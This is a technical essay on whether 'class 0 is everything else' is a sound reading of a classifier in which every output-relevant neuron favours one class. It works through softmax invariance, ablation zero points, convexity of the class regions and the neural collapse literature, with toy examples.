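# When one class has no neurons of its own: is "class 0 is everything else" a sound reading of a classifier?

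## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and ordinary mail, or photographs into kinds of clothing. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, a classifier can work well without its makers knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how, by tracing an output back through the network's parts.

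In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes how he trained a network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes by a rule of his own, and challenged others to recover the rule. The names "class 0" and "class 1" don't refer to the digits 0 and 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. They credit Kola Ayonrinde with observing that every significant neuron in the last layer before the output pushed the network towards class 1, and none towards class 0. In their write-up, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023), they called this atypical, since one would expect some neurons for each class, and said it may suggest that "class 0 is just everything else".

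The remark was an aside and its wording was cautious. It is also ambiguous in two ways, and seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### From input to answer

A classifier of this kind is made of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute that number, the neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds its own constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. Training sets the weights and biases.

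Lecture slides from Princeton University list several options for the fixed function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh maps any total to a value between −1 and 1, so a neuron that uses it can have a negative activation. According to *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the inventors of the artificial neuron used a cruder switch that gives 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. People still talk about neurons "firing" as if they were such switches, but a ReLU neuron can fire to different degrees.

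The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. After the last of them, the network computes one raw score for each class, called its logit, which is again a weighted sum of activations plus a bias. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In a three-class example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The largest logit always gets the largest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the only difference that matters is the class 1 logit minus the class 0 logit, called the logit difference here. If it is positive, the network predicts class 1.

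A network small enough to work by hand shows all of this at once. Its input is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, which in the training data always lie between 0 and 5. It has two hidden neurons:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y - 1), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x - 1)$$

Neuron A fires when *x* exceeds *y* by more than 1, and neuron B fires when *y* exceeds *x* by more than 1. The class 1 logit is 2A + 2B. The class 0 logit is 1.5 − A − B, where 1.5 is the class's bias.

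When *x* = 4 and *y* = 1, neuron A's total is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and neuron B's total is −4, which ReLU turns into 0. The logits are 4 for class 1 and −0.5 for class 0, so the logit difference is 4.5 and the network predicts class 1 with a probability of about 99%. When *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, both totals are −1, so both activations are 0. The logits are then 0 for class 1 and 1.5 for class 0, so the logit difference is −1.5 and the network predicts class 0 with a probability of about 82%.

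Here, as in the digit classifier, no neuron pushes towards class 0. Whenever A or B fires, the class 1 logit goes up and the class 0 logit goes down. Only the constant favours class 0, and a neuron has to fire strongly enough to outweigh it. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 1.8, for example, neuron A has an activation of 0.2, but the logit difference is −0.9, so the answer is still class 0.

This example needs a hidden layer. Dive into Deep Learning explains that without one, the boundary between two classes is always flat, so each class lies on one side of it. In the toy network, class 0 is a strip down the middle with class 1 on both sides, and separating them takes at least two detectors.

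### Two claims in one phrase

"Everything else" could mean everything else among the inputs the network was built for, or everything else whatsoever.

On the narrow meaning, the phrase describes a default rule under which the network outputs class 0 unless a class-1 detector fires strongly enough. StefanHex summarizes the digit classifier this way: if either of two groups of detectors fires strongly enough, the output is class 1, and otherwise it is class 0. On the wide meaning, the phrase is a stronger, catch-all claim that the network also assigns class 0 to inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat or a square of static.

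The catch-all claim follows from the default rule only if we also assume that unfamiliar inputs leave the class-1 detectors inactive. The default rule determines the classifier's output when the detectors are inactive. Whether an unfamiliar input leaves them inactive depends on what they respond to, and training tested that only on familiar inputs.

A household smoke alarm illustrates the gap. It has no sensor for safety. It is silent unless something triggers its smoke sensor, so the default rule describes it. But it isn't silent for everything other than smoke, since steam from a shower, dust, or a small insect in the chamber can set it off. Other things, such as carbon monoxide, leave it silent. Whether an unfamiliar thing sets off the alarm depends on how it affects the sensor.

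The toy network behaves the same way. Both *x* = 900, *y* = 900 and *x* = 900, *y* = 2 are far outside the training range. The first input leaves both neurons at zero, so the network assigns it to class 0 with the same 82% probability as *x* = 3, *y* = 3. The second gives neuron A an activation of 897, and the network assigns it to class 1 with a probability that rounds to 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In this network, the default rule always holds, but the catch-all claim is false.

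There is a hint that the digit classifier resembles the toy in this respect. Casper's secret rule measured each image's distance from one reference image by adding up the differences pixel by pixel. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and images in the band between got the label 0. An image stranger than any digit may well lie beyond that band, where the rule gives a 1. The trained network may not follow the rule that far out, but nothing in the rule makes strange images especially likely to get the label 0.

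### Four ways to get the same picture

The second ambiguity concerns the inside of the network. If an interpreter sees only that all the significant neurons push towards class 1, at least four mechanisms could be producing the negative logit difference when the network answers class 0. The toy network can implement each of them, and in every version an ordinary class 0 input produces the same logit difference of −1.5.

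On the constant-default reading, the network predicts class 0 because the final bias favours it and nothing overcomes that bias. The toy network currently works this way, since its score for class 0 is a single learned number that is the same for every input. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning has the same structure. A shopper chooses between apples, oranges and neither, and "neither" has a fixed score of 0, so it becomes the most probable choice when both fruits score below 0.

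On the resting-vote reading, the push towards class 0 comes from the class-1 neurons themselves. A neuron's resting activation is its value on inputs that lack what it detects, and this value need not be zero. If we delete the constant 1.5 from the toy network and let A and B rest at −0.25 each, the two resting neurons contribute −1.5 to the logit difference, because each unit of activation moves it by 3. The choice of activation function limits this reading. A ReLU neuron's activation never goes below zero, so a ReLU neuron whose weights favour class 1 cannot push towards class 0 outright. It can only push towards class 1 less than it does on average.

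There may also be a positive signal for class 0 that, on the distributed reading, is spread over so many neurons that none looks dedicated to it. Suppose the toy network has no constant and no resting vote, but has fifty additional neurons that each have an activation of 1 on ordinary class 0 inputs and each move the logit difference by −0.03. Together they contribute −1.5. On a chart that ranks neurons by their effect, A and B would each be a hundred times larger than any of the fifty, which would look like noise. Class 0 would then be represented by a pattern across neurons, and the word "significant" in the original observation allows for this possibility.

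On the upstream-inhibition reading, earlier layers do detect features of class 0, and these features suppress the class-1 neurons. For example, suppose a single neuron, C = ReLU(2 − *f*), replaces A and B, where *f* is the activation of an earlier neuron that detects some feature typical of class 0, and the logit difference is 3C − 1.5. When the feature is missing, *f* is 0, C is 2 and the logit difference is 4.5. When the feature is strongly present, with *f* at 2 or more, C is 0 and the logit difference is −1.5. The class-0 detector is in the earlier layer, and its only visible effect in the last hidden layer is that the class-1 neuron is inactive.

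Neuron C is a case of encoded absence, meaning that its activation rises because some concept is missing from the input. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves by construction that networks can contain such neurons. The construction uses a negative weight from the neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive potential that keeps the new neuron active when the concept is missing. In the toy version, a constant of 2 supplies the potential. If another concept supplies it instead, the neuron encodes a combination, such as "a round outline is present and a crossbar is absent". The proof gives no reason to think that a particular network uses this mechanism.

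These readings can be true together. In the example, once neuron C is at zero, the constant 1.5 again tips the balance to class 0. Upstream inhibition describes how the class-1 neurons fall silent, and the constant default describes what happens next. The default rule is compatible with the constant default, the resting vote and upstream inhibition, if neuron C counts as a class-1 detector. It fails on the distributed reading, because when A, B and the fifty small neurons are all silent, the logit difference is 0 and the network favors neither class.

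### What depends on the choice

Suppose a spam filter labels spam as class 1 and ordinary mail as class 0, and a user asks why it let a message through. If class 0 is a constant default, the only accurate answer is a list of what the filter checked for and did not find, because no word in the message counted in its favour. With a resting vote, the answer can also rank the inactive detectors by how much each contributed to the decision. On the distributed reading, the answer can cite positive evidence, but that evidence consists of many faint traits of ordinary mail, so naming only two or three would mislead. With upstream inhibition, the answer can be specific. For example, the message may have greeted the recipient by name, which switched off a neuron that would otherwise have flagged it.

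The readings also imply different behavior on new inputs. Suppose each version of the toy network receives an input that contains nothing any detector, early or late, responds to. With the constant default or the resting vote, the logit difference is −1.5 and the output is class 0. In the distributed version the difference is 0, a tie. In the upstream version nothing suppresses neuron C, so the difference is 4.5 and the network assigns class 1 a probability of 99%. A spam filter built like the upstream version would block a message in a language absent from its training data, because the message lacks the features of ordinary mail. A filter with a constant default would let the message through unless something in it activated a spam detector.

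Since all four versions agree on ordinary class 0 inputs, a high score on familiar test data cannot tell them apart. One of the three ways Casper lists to evaluate interpretability work is whether it yields new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs. By that standard, "class 0 is just everything else" is incomplete, because we can't use it to predict what the classifier does with the empty input without knowing which mechanism it refers to.

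## What the output weights can and cannot show

The observation about the digit classifier concerned its output weights. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has two output weights, $w_1$, which multiplies its activation in the class 1 logit, and $w_0$, which multiplies the same activation in the class 0 logit. Because the logits go through a softmax, a positive weight into one class's logit does not by itself show that the neuron supports that class.

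### Only the difference matters

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, as the previous section noted, and the reason is a cancellation. With logits $z_1$ and $z_0$, the probability of class 1 is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_0}}.$$

Adding a number *c* to both logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $p_1$ by $e^{z_1}$ gives $p_1 = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)})$, which depends only on the difference between the logits.

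The same cancellation applies to weights. A neuron with activation *h* adds $w_1 h$ to the class 1 logit and $w_0 h$ to the class 0 logit. If we add *a* to both weights, both logits change by *ah*. This amount depends on the input, but it cancels because it is the same for both logits. The weight pairs $(w_1, w_0)$ of (3, 1), (1, −1) and (5, 3) are therefore equivalent. With an activation of 2 and no biases, they produce logits of (6, 2), (2, −2) and (10, 6), all of which give class 1 a probability of about 98%.

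No experiment on the network's answers could distinguish the weight pairs (3, 1) and (1, −1), because both have the same difference $w_1 - w_0$. They look different only when each weight is read separately, since (3, 1) then seems to support both classes, while (1, −1) seems to support class 1 and oppose class 0. "Pushes for class 1" and "pushes against class 0" therefore describe the same fact, and "class 0 has no neurons" can only mean that no active neuron has a negative $w_1 - w_0$.

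A programmer can remove the class 0 weights. Calvin University's *Preparation 5*, a page of course notes, shows that a softmax layer with two outputs is equivalent to a layer with a single output. Subtracting one class's score from both scores fixes that class's score at 0, so the network only has to compute the other. If the programmer subtracts class 0's score, class 0 has no weights from any neuron, whatever the network has learned. Subtracting class 1's score instead would leave class 1 with none.

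Training doesn't give the separate weights a meaning either. The gradient, which determines how training changes each logit, is the predicted probability minus the correct one. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 and the label is class 1, the gradient is −0.3 for class 1 and +0.3 for class 0. A step of gradient descent then raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_0$ by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. Proving this for the two-class model is an exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning*. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives it from the general rule that whenever shifting a set of parameters by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged, their sum keeps its initial value under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps.

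Suppose a neuron starts with random weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and training brings the difference between them to 2. The weights end at 1.2 and −0.8. If they had started at 2.1 and 1.9, they would have ended at 3 and 1. The sign of $w_0$ here depends on the starting values, not on the data.

Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. This pushes the sum $w_0 + w_1$ towards zero and favours equal and opposite weights. Among pairs with a difference of 2, for example, the sum of squares is 34 for (5, 3), 10 for (3, 1) and only 2 for (1, −1). If every neuron has a positive $w_1$ and a matching negative $w_0$, weight decay may be the cause.

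### More than two classes

With three or more classes there is no single difference between weights to read, but adding the same number to all of a neuron's output weights still doesn't change the classifier's predictions. One way to remove this ambiguity is to centre the weights by subtracting their average. If a neuron's weights for cat, chicken and dog are 4, 3 and 2, the centred weights are 1, 0 and −1. The neuron favours cat over chicken and chicken over dog, even though all the raw weights are positive.

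The centred weight of 0 for chicken does not mean that the neuron leaves chicken's probability alone. As the activation *h* increases, the logarithm of class *k*'s probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial h} = w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j,$$

where the sum is an average of the weights in which likelier classes count for more. If dog has a probability of 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each, that average is 2.15, so the rate for chicken is +0.85. If cat has the 0.90 instead, the average is 3.85 and the rate is −0.85. Centring uses the plain average, which is the right one only when all classes are equally likely. A class with no positive centred weights could therefore still gain from a neuron that suppresses its main rival. With two classes this complication disappears, because pushing one class down always pushes the other up.

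The same ambiguity arises in multinomial logistic regression, which is softmax applied directly to measured variables. Statisticians often handle it by choosing one class as the reference category and setting its coefficients to zero. In *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*, Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) use such a model to sort cells into types by gene activity. They note that one can give each of *K* types its own coefficients, or keep only *K* − 1 sets of differences from the last type.

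The reference category is a point of comparison, so its zero coefficients are not findings. *A multivariate statistical approach to predict COVID‐19 count data* models movement between categories and sets the coefficients for staying in the same category to zero so that the model has a unique solution. The other coefficients then measure the tendency to move relative to the tendency to stay, so factors can still affect whether a case stays where it is.

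The choice of reference does matter when a model penalizes large coefficients. *Regularized Latent Class Analysis for Polytomous Item Responses*, which analyzes answers to test questions, takes the correct answer as the reference, so its penalty applies only to the coefficients for wrong answers. It also mentions the alternative of requiring the parameters to sum to zero, which amounts to centring them. Like class 0 in the digit classifier, a reference category has nothing attached to it, but any class can be made the reference by subtracting its weights from those of every class. This subtraction cannot, however, produce or remove a pattern in which every weight difference has the same sign.

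### Where zero sits

Knowing the sign of a weight difference tells us what happens when a neuron's activation goes up. It doesn't tell us what the neuron contributes when it is quiet, and a small example shows why. A single number *s* feeds two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s - 2).$$

The logit difference is $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$. When *s* is 5, $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 0, and the difference is 3. When *s* is 0, both neurons are at zero and the difference is −1. The difference is positive when *s* is above 3.5 or below −2.5, so the network outputs class 1 there and class 0 in between.

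Now define $h' = h - 1$ for each neuron, so that a quiet neuron reads −1 instead of 0. To keep the function the same, the constant has to change from −1 to +3:

$$2h_1' + 2h_2' + 3 = 2(h_1 - 1) + 2(h_2 - 1) + 3 = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1.$$

The rewritten network gives the same answer to every input, but it can respond differently to ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with a chosen value. Suppose we set the second neuron to zero at *s* = 0. In the original network, $h_2$ was already zero, so the logit difference stays at −1 and the answer is class 0. In the rewritten network, $h_2'$ was −1, so the logit difference rises to +1 and the answer becomes class 1. If the activation were instead shifted the other way, so that a quiet neuron has activation +1, setting it to zero would strengthen class 0.

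| Reading of a quiet neuron | Logit difference | Value at *s* = 0 | After setting the second neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$ | −1 | −1 (class 0) |
| −1 | $2h_1' + 2h_2' + 3$ | −1 | +1 (class 1) |
| +1 | $2h_1'' + 2h_2'' - 5$ | −1 | −3 (class 0) |

The reason is that setting $h_2'$ to zero is the same as setting $h_2$ to 1, the value it would have if *s* were −3. An interpreter who does this to remove a signal actually inserts one, since what counts as "absence of signal" depends on where zero is placed.

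This also means that no set of inputs and outputs can favour one of the previous section's two readings over the other. The constant-default reading fits the original network, where a constant of −1 favours class 0 when both neurons are quiet. The resting-vote reading fits the version where quiet neurons have the value −1, because the constant there favours class 1 by 3 and each of the two quiet neurons contributes −2. Both versions compute the same function but measure neuron values from different zeros. The difference can still matter to someone who edits the network, because the readings describe different ways of storing its numbers.

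A similar problem can occur with inputs instead of hidden neurons. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which gave a second network with the same weights and predictions. They tested whether methods that score each pixel's contribution to an answer gave the same results for both networks. Integrated gradients, which scores pixels by comparison with a reference image, gave different results when the reference was an image of zeros, because that image is all black in the original encoding and all white in the shifted one.

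When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the darkest value in the data as the reference, the results agreed, because that value shifts with the pixels. But when they shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern rather than a uniform amount, a checkerboard appeared in the scores even with the black reference image. A method that derives its reference from how the data vary was unaffected.

Hidden neurons can also be measured against a reference drawn from data, which removes the dependence on zero. If the reference input is *s* = 0, every version in the table gives a logit difference of −1 at the reference, plus 2 for each unit by which either neuron rises above its reference value. The reference inputs still have to be chosen, and "the neuron is absent" then means "the neuron behaves as it does on those inputs".

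### The shape of class 0

The signs of the weight differences constrain the shape of class 0's region. In the two-neuron network, that region is a single interval, from −2.5 to 3.5, with class 1 on both sides. A similar result holds for a layer of any number of ReLU neurons, provided no weight difference is negative.

Let *x* stand for the list of activations that the layer receives. Each neuron computes $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $a_i$ is its list of incoming weights, $b_i$ is its bias, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The logit difference is

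$$L(x) = \beta + \sum_i d_i h_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the difference between the two class biases and every weight difference $d_i$ is positive. The claim is that *L* is convex. This means that at any point on the straight line between two inputs, *L* is no greater than the corresponding mixture of its values at the two ends.

The proof starts with one neuron. Take two inputs, *x* and *y*, and mix them in proportions *t* and 1 − *t*. The neuron's total before ReLU is then the same mixture of its two separate totals, *u* and *v*. Since neither *u* nor *v* exceeds its own ReLU,

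$$t\,u + (1-t)\,v \;\le\; t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v).$$

The right-hand side is also at least 0. ReLU of the mixture is the larger of the left-hand side and 0, so it cannot exceed the right-hand side. Multiplying by a positive $d_i$ preserves this inequality, as do summing over neurons and adding a constant. Therefore

$$L(t\,x + (1-t)\,y) \;\le\; t\,L(x) + (1-t)\,L(y).$$

If the network assigns class 0 to both *x* and *y*, neither *L*(*x*) nor *L*(*y*) is positive, so *L* is not positive anywhere on the line segment between them. Ties count as class 0 here, so the whole segment is class 0. The class 0 region is therefore convex, and class 1 is everything outside it.

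Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for networks of any depth. The output is a convex function of the input if the weights between hidden layers and into the output are never negative and every activation function is convex and never decreases, as with ReLU. The biases and the weights that act directly on the input can have either sign. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) still builds on this rule. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, applied the rule to two-class classifiers and proved that one class's region is always a closed convex set. They also proved the converse, that every non-empty closed convex set is that class's region for some classifier of this kind.

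Many inputs far from the familiar ones must therefore land in class 1. From any starting point, if an input keeps moving in a direction that raises the total of neuron *i*, that neuron's activation eventually grows without limit. The other neurons can't offset this because none can contribute less than zero, so the logit difference becomes positive and stays positive. An input can keep moving away forever and stay in class 0 only if its direction raises no neuron's total. That is why the toy network of the previous section gave class 0 for (900, 900), which lies along its class 0 strip, and class 1 for (900, 2), which lies far to one side.

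So the default rule can hold while the catch-all claim fails even more badly than it did there. In the two-neuron example, class 0 is an interval 6 units long and class 1 is the rest of the line, so "class 1 is everything else" would be the better description. Adding detectors usually leaves fewer directions that raise none of them. If the incoming weights of *n* neurons point in mutually perpendicular directions, a random direction has only a $1/2^n$ chance of raising none of them, or about one in a thousand for ten neurons. Real unfamiliar inputs don't lie in random directions, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real classifier would answer class 1.

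The argument holds only if every neuron in the layer has a non-negative weight difference, including any that never fire on familiar data. Suppose the two-neuron network also contains $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 10)$ with a weight difference of −5, and that *s* never exceeds 8 in training. An interpreter who checked only the active neurons would miss $h_3$. Once *s* passes 10, the logit difference becomes 43 − 3*s*, and beyond about 14.3 the network predicts class 0 again. The argument also requires an activation function like ReLU. Tanh isn't convex, and it levels off at 1, so a tanh neuron may never overcome the bias, however large its total becomes.

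### From the layer to the image

These conclusions apply to the space of inputs to the last hidden layer, not to the space of pixels. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that their result may not hold when another transformation comes before the convex part, as the earlier layers do in an ordinary network. Suppose the number *s* in the two-neuron example is |*p*| − 5, where *p* is the brightness of a pixel measured from some midpoint. (Two ReLU neurons can compute |*p*|.) The network then outputs class 0 when *p* is between 2.5 and 8.5, or between −8.5 and −2.5. The class 0 region is now in two pieces, and the point halfway between them belongs to class 1.

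Earlier layers also limit how large an activation can get. Neuron C in the previous section computed ReLU(2 − *f*), where *f* was the activation of an earlier neuron. If that earlier neuron is a ReLU, *f* cannot fall below zero, so C's activation cannot exceed 2. Similarly, a bizarre image may produce ordinary activations in the last hidden layer. Whether it ends up in class 0 then depends on how the earlier layers transform it, which the output weights don't show.

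A convex class 0 region also doesn't imply that the class is a natural cluster. Convexity is a strong restriction on a line, where class 0 can occupy the middle but not both ends, but it is much weaker in many dimensions. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as a mixture of the dog pictures, and each dog picture as a mixture of the cat pictures. They failed for every picture. So some convex region contains all the dog pictures and no cat pictures, and vice versa.

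Even random points can be separated this way. Pfrommer and colleagues consider two sets of points drawn from the same uniform distribution and the probability that some convex region contains all of one set and none of the other. With two points in each set, the probability is at least 42% in three dimensions and 100% in four. Separation is always possible when there are at least as many dimensions as points. So a wide layer could separate a finite training set with class-1 detectors alone, even if the labels were arbitrary. Training may not find such a solution, though. Without a transformation in front, their convex classifier reached only 73.4% accuracy on the cat and dog pictures it was trained on, although they had proved that a perfect one exists.

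### What the weights leave undecided

For a ReLU layer, the weights help narrow down the four readings. If no weight difference is negative, the logit difference cannot fall below $\beta$, the difference between the class biases. Apart from exact ties, such a network can output class 0 only if $\beta$ is negative, so a final bias that favours class 0 must be part of the explanation. No neuron in that layer supplies positive evidence for class 0, alone or with others.

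But this requires checking every neuron, including those with small weights, which the distributed reading depends on. The fifty small-weight neurons in the previous section mattered only because each had an activation of 1 on class 0 inputs. With the same weights but activations of 0.01, they would contribute −0.015 in total instead of −1.5. To tell these cases apart, we have to run the network on data and add up the small contributions.

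Measuring resting activations also requires data. A bias difference of −1 with neurons that rest at zero gives the same logit difference as a bias difference of −5 with resting neurons that contribute +4. If the activation function can go below zero, as tanh can, even the sign of the bias difference does not reliably show which class the classifier favours at rest, because neurons that rest at negative values can outweigh a bias towards class 1.

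The output weights give no information about upstream inhibition. A neuron that detects a feature of class 1 directly could have the same output weights as neuron C. Telling the two cases apart requires the weights into the neuron and some knowledge of what the earlier neurons detect.

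## Why training may leave one class without neurons

A layer can separate two classes with detectors for both, or with detectors for one and a bias towards the other. Training lowers a loss that is high when answers are wrong or uncertain, usually together with a penalty on large weights. If class 1 detectors alone reach the same loss with a smaller penalty, training may tend towards the solution without class 0 neurons.

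### Neural collapse

Much of the theory on this question uses the unconstrained features model. A classifier's features are the activations of its last hidden layer. In a real network, all the earlier layers shape these features, which makes the loss very hard to analyse. The unconstrained features model drops those layers and treats each training example's features as numbers that training can set freely, subject to a penalty on their squares. The usual justification is that a large enough network can approximate any function, so it can give its training examples almost any features.

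The model reproduces a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). As they kept training networks that already made no errors on their training examples, the features of each class drew together around the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages had equal lengths and pointed as far apart as possible, which for two classes means in opposite directions.

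That subtraction hides whether a class has its own neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the average activations are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 0. Each class has its own neuron, and subtracting the overall average of (½, ½) leaves (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which are opposite. Now suppose the averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so that class 0 has no neuron. Subtracting the overall average of (1, 0) leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are also opposite. *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) notes more generally that it is unclear how to infer the original arrangement from the centred one.

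*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves that when features cannot be negative, the features that minimize the training loss are at right angles for different classes. Two non-negative feature vectors are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both, so each class gets its own neurons, as StefanHex expected of the digit classifier. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives the same pattern for two classes in a network with one hidden layer and actual inputs, provided the classes' inputs point in sufficiently different directions.

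However, Dang and colleagues' model has no output bias. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) includes one, for classes of equal size, and notes that shifting the features can make them all non-negative without changing the loss, because the bias can offset the shift. This is the change of zero point from the previous section, and it can turn activations of 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0 into 2 and 0. Class 0 then has no features, and the bias makes the classifier choose it. The shifted features are larger, so this solution may not minimise the loss once the loss includes a penalty on feature size.

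### Unequal class sizes

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied datasets in which some classes have many more examples than others. Their model, which omits biases, predicted that once the imbalance passes a threshold, the output weights of all the rare classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse and observed it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with seven common classes and three rare ones. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together. For one common loss, collapse is certain once a single class makes up 92.92% of the data.

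With only two classes, a rare class has no other rare class to merge with. But Dang and colleagues also found a threshold below which a single class loses its features altogether. This happens to a class with *n* examples if

$$n \le N^2\,\frac{K}{K-1}\,\lambda_W \lambda_H,$$

where *N* is the total number of examples, *K* is the number of classes, and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the penalties on weights and features. With 800 examples of one class, 200 of the other and $\lambda_W\lambda_H = 0.0001$, the threshold is 200, so the rare class loses its features. The benefit of having features grows with the number of examples, while their price grows only with its square root, so the price first outweighs the benefit in small classes.

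In this model, the class without features does not become a default. The network has no bias, so that class's examples get a logit of 0 for both classes, which is a tie. Ordinary training settings may also be far from the threshold. For the penalties and class sizes in Dang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the formula gives a threshold of 1 or 10 examples, depending on the network, and their smallest class had 1,000. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related check, in which the share of the rare classes' signal lying in directions that the network ignores showed no consistent trend as imbalance grew.

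Adding an unpenalised bias changes the result. *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (Liu, 2024) compares models with and without one, using squared error and allowing negative features. Without a bias, small classes again lose their features. With one, each class's optimal bias equals its share of the data, and the features average to zero over all examples. For an 80/20 split, the biases are 0.8 and 0.2. The bias supplies part of the common class's score, and that class's features must be a quarter as long as the rare class's for the average to be zero.

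Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, penalized the bias instead. They found that the effect of imbalance fades as the dataset grows, if the ratio of class sizes stays fixed.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, removed the asymmetry by averaging the loss within each class before averaging across classes. They proved that the standard arrangement then returns, with equal biases, regardless of class sizes. But they fixed every feature list at length 1, so no class could have ended up with zero features. They also considered classes that have output weights but no training examples. Under binary cross-entropy, a loss that scores each class separately, the bias of such a class keeps moving further against it, so a class that is empty in this sense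 is never predicted and cannot serve as the default.

### What each arrangement costs

The following calculation is original to this report. It combines non-negative features, as in Dang and colleagues' model, with an unpenalised bias, as in one of Liu's models. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights and every example's squared features.

Suppose the logit difference must be at least *m* for every class 1 example and at most −*m* for every class 0 example. Let $p_1$ be the amount that class 1's features add to the logit difference, $p_0$ the amount that class 0's features subtract from it, and $\beta$ the difference between the class biases. The cheapest solution just meets both requirements:

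$$p_1 + \beta = m, \qquad -p_0 + \beta = -m.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $p_1 + p_0 = 2m$. The features have to contribute a total of $2m$, but the bias can adjust to any split of that total between the classes.

To find the price of $p_1$, suppose one neuron has activation *h* on each of the $n_1$ examples of class 1 and a weight difference of *d*, so that $p_1 = dh$. Its penalty is $d^2 + n_1 h^2$. Since $(d - \sqrt{n_1}\,h)^2$ cannot be negative, this penalty is at least $2\sqrt{n_1}\,p_1$, and choosing $d = \sqrt{n_1}\,h$ achieves that minimum. Dividing the work among several neurons doesn't lower it. The same reasoning applies to class 0, so the least total cost is proportional to

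$$p_1\sqrt{n_1} + p_0\sqrt{n_0}.$$

Every split has the same penalty when the classes are equal in size. If one class is rarer, each unit of contribution adds less to the penalty in that class, so the split with the lowest penalty leaves the common class without features. In the table, class 1 has 20% of the examples and class 0 has 80%. A unit of contribution adds twice as much to the penalty in class 0, because $\sqrt{0.8}$ is twice $\sqrt{0.2}$.

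| Which class has features | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | $\beta$ | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class only | 2*m* | 0 | −*m* | 2 |
| Both equally | *m* | *m* | 0 | 3 |
| Common class only | 0 | 2*m* | *m* | 4 |

In the row with the lowest penalty, all neurons push towards class 1 and the bias favours class 0, which is the constant-default reading. This result doesn't depend on the exact margin. For any loss that depends only on the logit difference, moving contribution from the common class to the rare class and shifting the bias to match lowers the penalty without changing any example's logit difference.

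The square roots depend on the questionable assumption that each example's features are penalized separately. Real weight decay penalizes the weights that produce the features, and it does so once, however many examples use them. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* justifies the feature penalty by arguing that the size of the weights limits the size of the features, but such a limit doesn't imply a separate penalty for each example. Fang and colleagues' model averages the feature penalty within each class. With that change, the square roots disappear and every split again has the same total penalty, even for unequal classes.

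With equal classes, even a small penalty on the bias would break the tie in favour of giving both classes neurons, because that split needs no bias. The calculation also ignores the earlier layers, which may detect one class much more easily than the other.

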